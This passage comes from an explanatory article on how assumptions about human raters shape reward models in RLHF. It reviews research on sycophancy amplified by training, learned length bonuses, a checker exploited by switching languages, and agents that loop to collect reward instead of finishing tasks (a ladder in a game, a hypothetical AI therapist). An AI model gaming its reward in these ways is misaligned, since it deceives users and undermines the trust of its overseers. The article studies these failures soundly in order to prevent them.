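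Zhang and colleagues did not test DeepHalo on chatbot answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* describes an experiment in which language models, not people, judged three answers at a time. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as in the example of the two buses. The effect was small, enough to move an even split to about 52.5% against 47.5%, and it was weaker within individual prompts.

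### A test for single scores

None of the studies described so far compares expectations, regret and range-frequency theory on single scores of chatbot answers. Researchers could make this comparison by first teaching people what each outcome is worth, as in the delivery game. For example, raters might learn how many points a customer gains from each feature and each dollar saved, then score a shopping assistant's recommendations. The researchers would then know the value of each recommendation and the best answer to each request.

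Raters would first practise with two assistants, one whose recommendations are usually worth 4 points and another whose recommendations are usually worth 8. They would then score several recommendations worth exactly 6 points, while the researchers changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Random error around worth | Comparison with a typical answer | Shortfall from the best answer | Range-frequency theory |
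|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation comes from the better assistant | No change | Lower score | No change | No change |
| The best product for that request is worth 10, not 7 | No change | No change | Lower score | No change |
| The other recommendations in the session are worth 2, 3, 7 and 10, not 2, 5, 5 and 10 | No change | No change | No change | Lower score |

In the last row, the average, worst and best recommendations have the same values in both sessions. Only the rank of the recommendation worth 6 changes, because it beats three of the others in one session and two in the other. If range and rank count equally, its predicted score falls from 4.75 to 4.

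Every rater should score both assistants. If each rater scored only one, correcting for strict and lenient raters would also remove the effect of expectations. A higher score for the better assistant would instead support the charitable reading described earlier.

Raters may well combine several of these comparisons, as participants in the delivery game seem to have done. Researchers could fit a weight for each comparison, then test the combination on held-out scores. A model that gives each of the seven scores equal probability has a loss of 1.95, and having raters score some recommendations twice would show how much lower the loss could get. Since wording influenced choices in the games, researchers could ask half the raters "How good is this recommendation?" and the other half "How well did the assistant do?"

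The first and last changes would also work with ordinary chatbot answers whose quality is unknown. Researchers would only need to show the same answer under two assistants' names, or alongside different sets of answers.

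## What follows when the assumed model is wrong

None of the rating models tested so far predicts people's judgments perfectly, so every reward model rests on an assumption that is at least partly wrong. Collecting more judgments reduces some of the resulting errors but leaves others unchanged, and training can make the unchanged ones matter more.

### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

In an earlier example, every rater gave long answers a bonus of 2 points, so a long answer worth 5 beat a short one worth 6 in 73% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices with a β of 1 will score the long answer 1 point higher than the short one, when the long answer should score 1 point lower.

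Random error typically moves the estimated gap about 0.23 points away from +1 with 100 choices, but only about 0.02 points with 10,000. More data therefore brings the estimate closer to +1, even though the correct gap is −1. Testing the reward model on new choices from the same raters won't reveal the problem, because those choices reflect the same bonus.

A systematic error does harm only if it favours some answers over others. A rater who gives every answer an extra point doesn't change which one scores highest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the labels hardly affected their accuracy. Random labels did more damage. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, was 0.804 when 25% of the labels were random, 0.722 at 75%, and 0.532 when all were, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

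The system also has to be able to exploit the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews training in which automatic checkers replace human raters. In one case, faulty tests accepted some wrong answers to programming problems. This inflated the reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems, and the effect did not grow over 800 training steps. In another, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. A length bonus is easy to exploit because a chatbot can make almost any answer longer.

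### How training amplifies a shared bias

Training can turn a moderate preference among raters into something close to a rule for the chatbot. In the usual method, a penalty keeps the chatbot near its starting point. The ideal result of this training has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(training strength × reward)

The weaker the penalty, the greater the training strength. If the chatbot starts by giving the long answer 20% of the time, the formula predicts the following:

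| Training strength | Long answers if raters are unbiased | Long answers if raters add the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | 3% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 93% |

Raters chose the long answer in 73% of comparisons, but the most strongly trained chatbot gives it 93% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. When training is weak, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Strong training can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward, as long as a few of them have exceptionally high rewards. If a chatbot almost never agrees with false beliefs at the start, training has little to amplify.

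To see how often reward models favour agreement, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward model gave higher rewards for agreeing with the mistake, choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with it. On the other prompts, choosing from more answers made agreement less likely.

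Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the length example, the equivalent penalty is 1 point, which would keep long answers at 20%. Removing the bias completely would take 2 points, which developers could calculate only if they knew the size of the bonus. Developers also need a reliable way to detect agreement, since a chatbot may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

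The researchers also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but it would be a reason to treat thumbs-up data with caution, because that data comes from the users who wrote the prompts.

Amplification also occurs outside chatbots. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work in which image classifiers exaggerated the correlations between gender and activity in their training data.

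### When developers mistake regret for reward

A length bonus changes how good an answer seems, but developers can also misunderstand what a judgment measures. In 2023, Knox and colleagues asked what happens when raters judge by regret but developers assume partial return. The trained model then gives each action a number close to its optimal advantage, which is the negative of its regret. The developers mistake this number for a reward and train an agent to maximize its total.

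If the numbers are exactly right, the mistake doesn't change the best behaviour. In the seven-square grid, a robot in the third square gets 0 for moving right and −2 for moving left. Its best possible total is 0, which it gets by heading straight for the goal. In any task, the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent can never gain by taking a worse action first.

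The mistake can speed up learning. The robot gets immediate feedback on whether a move was good, so it doesn't have to work out the move's later consequences. In simulations of 100 small tasks, agents learned faster from these numbers than from the true rewards.

In practice, the numbers contain errors. Choices between segments of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to every move, which is the identifiability problem described earlier. If the reward model adds 0.5 to every move, the robot gets +0.5 for moving right and −1.5 for moving left. Moving right and back then loses 1 point, so the robot still heads for the goal. If the constant is 1.5, the same round trip earns 1 point, and the robot can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

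Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that behaviour would depend on loops, meaning paths that return to where they started. An agent would avoid finishing the task if any loop earned a positive total, and would try to finish, even when it should keep going, if every loop lost points. The researchers tested this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing agents that treated the numbers as rewards and maximized the total with agents that took the action with the highest number. Performance was the same in 93% of the runs. The prediction was correct in 73 of the 75 runs where performance differed, and the differences in the other two were small.

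Developers can reduce the problem by including segments that continue after a task ends, when the agent receives no more reward. In the simulations, this brought the best action's score closer to 0, but not all the way. Developers who are confident that raters judge by regret can avoid the problem by having the agent take the action with the highest score.

Developers often train a chatbot to get the highest reward for its next reply and ignore later turns in the conversation. This is hard to justify if the reward model's output is a reward, because a clarifying question, for example, helps only in a later turn. If the output is an advantage, it already includes that later benefit, so the chatbot should choose the reply with the highest score.

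This makes a common practice easier to justify, but it isn't evidence that raters consider later turns. The difference matters if developers add up the numbers over a whole conversation or a long task, where the arbitrary constant matters again. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that partial return is safe to rely on.

### When a system pursues a step for its own sake

People often value something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer their taste, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking vegetables more often.

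The researchers use a three-state model to show how serious this mistake can be. In the first state, an agent waits and earns nothing. At each step, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which earns a large reward, after which it has to wait again.

Suppose the chance of leaving the first state is 1 in 100 and the goal earns 20 points. If the agent always moves on when it can, the states have these values:

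| State | True reward | Value compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 |

A state one step from the goal is nearly as valuable as the goal itself. Raters who look ahead, as in the bootstrapped return model, will prefer segments that end in such a state. Marklund and colleagues prove that if developers assume partial return and these raters compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward will equal the value plus a constant, even with unlimited data.

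An agent trained on this reward earns 18.6 points per step by staying in the intermediate state. If it moved on to the goal, it would then have to wait about 100 steps for another chance, so it stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

A much smaller error can cause the same behaviour. Suppose the developers get the other two rewards right. The agent will still not move on if the learned reward for the intermediate state is more than about 0.2 points, which is 1% of the reward for the goal.

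Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high for reaching a promising position, and the agent could keep collecting it indefinitely.

Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then gradually increase the time. If the AI system learns from choices between therapists' transcripts, it may learn to value the one-minute exercise as an end in itself. A cured patient would leave, so the system would get more reward by repeating the exercise forever.

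In the three-state model, the problem arises only if there is a large reward that the agent can't collect often and an unrewarding state with a high value that it can occupy without limit. The proof covers only this model, and real reward models probably mix reward and value in less tidy ways. A chatbot that answers a single question has no intermediate state to return to, so the risk is greater for agents that act over many steps.

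Value and advantage have very different effects when developers use them as rewards. Staying in the intermediate state has a value of 18.6 but an advantage of about −1.2, because the agent could have moved on to the goal. The advantage subtracts what the agent could already expect, so the agent gets no credit for remaining in a good position.

### What happens when a researcher swaps the labels

The effect of errors in human judgments on training is hard to measure because nobody knows which judgments are wrong. Wu therefore added artificial errors to a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of them. Wu then trained reward models based on two language models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

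One measure was the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers, which Wu calls the reward signal. It fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa, and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, changed much less:

| Share of labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

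The Boltzmann formula explains most of this difference. If 20% of labels are swapped at random, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.57, and a gap of 4 looks like 1.3. The gaps shrink but keep their direction, so a measure based only on their order barely changes. The smaller signal may not be a serious problem either, because developers can rescale the rewards if all gaps shrink by about the same proportion.

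More worryingly, random errors in the labels made the reward model's systematic preference for longer answers more prominent. With 30% of labels swapped, the model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels about 20% of the time, and the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29. With half the labels swapped, so that the choices contained no information, the model still tended to rank longer answers higher.

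Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and measured the quality of the chosen answers with a separate score. With the original labels, choosing from 64 answers raised this quality score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, the quality score didn't improve, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. The quality score came from the reward model trained on the original labels, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

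Wu reversed the preference labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left most of it intact. But raters who can't tell two answers apart would still get about half of the close pairs right, so reversing all of them is more like a bias shared by all raters than ordinary uncertainty.

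Wu's choice blindness experiment can't show how many labels in real datasets are wrong, because the swaps came after people had chosen. Estimates vary widely. Wu assumes that 10–15% of the labels in this dataset were already wrong, based on 63% agreement between annotators and researchers. That seems low, because 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% for each group if both made independent errors equally often, or 37% for the annotators if the researchers were always right. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the same dataset, compared with 3.6% for HelpSteer. Some of the labels counted as errors probably reflect differences in taste.

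### Giving less weight to doubtful judgments

Developers can prevent some errors while collecting judgments, for example by training raters, correcting for order or waiting for outcomes. They can also change how much each existing judgment counts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this by varying β. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula turns this into a β between 0 and 1:

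β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

One test of this used questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, each with one biased and one unbiased answer. The training labels were constructed so that the biased answer won three times out of four. Before training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary training with a fixed β, this fell to about 1.8% for every value of β tested. After training with a separate β for each choice, it rose to 67.6%.

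A fixed β didn't help because lowering it reduces the weight of good and bad judgments alike. The new method lets a minority of trusted choices outweigh a majority of suspicious ones. Because its β depends on which answer the rater chose, the probabilities of the two possible choices need not add up to 1, so the method is no longer strictly a rating model.

The method depends on the language model recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was at most 1 point. The method also needed 20 labelled examples of each type to correct cases where the model consistently had the direction wrong.

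The questions had correct answers, which makes it easier to justify overruling people. If raters prefer a warm reply to a concise one, nobody can be as confident that they are biased. The paper acknowledges that overruling them risks being paternalistic.

Developers can estimate how reliable each rater is instead of judging each choice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which several people judged each pair. Like the earlier method with a separate β for each rater, its method estimates the raters' reliability and the true preferences together. It also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If the raters are equally reliable, a 3–2 vote gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous one.

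The researchers added this method to three ways of training a language model directly on choices. These are some of the win rates on Arena-Hard, an automatic test with difficult user requests:

| Model, training method and dataset | Before training | Ordinary training | With reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
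| Llama-3-8B, SimPO, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 6.1% | 26.1% |

DPO stands for Direct Preference Optimization, and SimPO is a variant of it. Most gains were modest, and a few results got slightly worse. The largest improvement came where ordinary training had failed badly, and even there the model did worse on this test than it had before training.

Part of the benefit probably comes from discarding unclear pairs. The method classified 29% of the pairs in MultiPref as ties and removed them, compared with 12% for a simple vote. When the researchers instead removed the pairs that raters were least confident about, the first win rate in the table rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the improvement from the full method.

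Reliability weighting can't correct a bias that raters share. If nearly everyone adds 2 points for length, those raters agree with one another and appear reliable. A rater who ignores length disagrees with them, and so gets less weight. As with similar methods, raters with unusual tastes can also be treated as careless.

### Do model judges make fewer mistakes?

Another remedy is to replace human raters with language models. A model doesn't get tired, and developers can test it thousands of times on the same answer. But its judgments can also depend on irrelevant information.

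*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier scores influence eight model judges. The judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptable. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave a randomly chosen previous score below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its share of acceptable scores by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its share of acceptable scores by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

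This differs somewhat from anchoring in people. In a closer look at some of the models, adding the information changed the scores considerably, but whether the earlier score was high or low within the range tested made little difference. The judges may have responded mainly to the information that the text had already failed. That is partly reasonable, since the judges had no information that the earlier score was random, but it is still a problem for developers who treat the new score as an independent opinion.

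In a second test, with data from a company and labels from people, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. This stopped the judge from correcting 48% of the errors it would otherwise have corrected, and turned about 10% of its correct judgments into errors. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor telling the judge to ignore the information reduced the overall effect on scores. It is safer to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

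Model judges can also have a stronger halo effect than people. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to score summaries on several qualities in one response. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores. On a scale from 1 to 100, the models they tested rarely gave scores below 70 and strongly favoured numbers such as 90 and 95.

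As described earlier, some of the models in Wu's experiment accepted a false claim about which answer they had preferred, but pressure had a much larger effect. When the user correctly stated the model's choice, but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. Using such easily swayed models as judges is therefore a poor way to stop chatbots from agreeing too much.

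All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. How good a judge has to be depends on the task, but one study, *Checking the Checkers*, gives a rough indication. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Are simple models good enough when the gaps are large?

Developers could reply that most of these problems concern answers that are close in quality. If one answer names the right president and the other names the wrong one, raters will choose the right one whether they judge by worth, expectation or regret. A 2-point bonus for length puts the worse answer ahead if it trails by 1 point, but not if it trails by 4.

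There is some evidence for this. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that people judge consistently when an answer violates a clear instruction, but vary more when one answer is more practical and the other more empathetic. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, raising the share of random labels from 25% to 75% lowered accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions only from 0.93 to 0.87, but lowered it on the hard chat questions from 0.68 to 0.55, not much better than guessing.

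Selecting the best of 16 answers shows what this means for training. Suppose the worth of the answers follows a bell curve, and raters' bias adds an unrelated amount with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model has learned the sum of the two. On average, the selected answer is better than a typical one by the following amounts:

| Standard deviation of worth | Improvement without the bias | Improvement with the bias | Share of the improvement lost |
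|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 55% |

A simple model is therefore good enough for removing clearly bad answers. But as a chatbot improves, its answers become more alike in quality, and the same bias has more influence on which one wins. Comparisons between several answers from one strong model usually belong in the bottom rows of the table. Shared errors also did the most damage on such close pairs in Wu's experiment.

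Large gaps protect less when developers misunderstand what a judgment measures. The agent in the three-state model gives up a goal worth 20 points. In the delivery game, with $50 at stake, the partial return model's first driver did far worse than a random driver.
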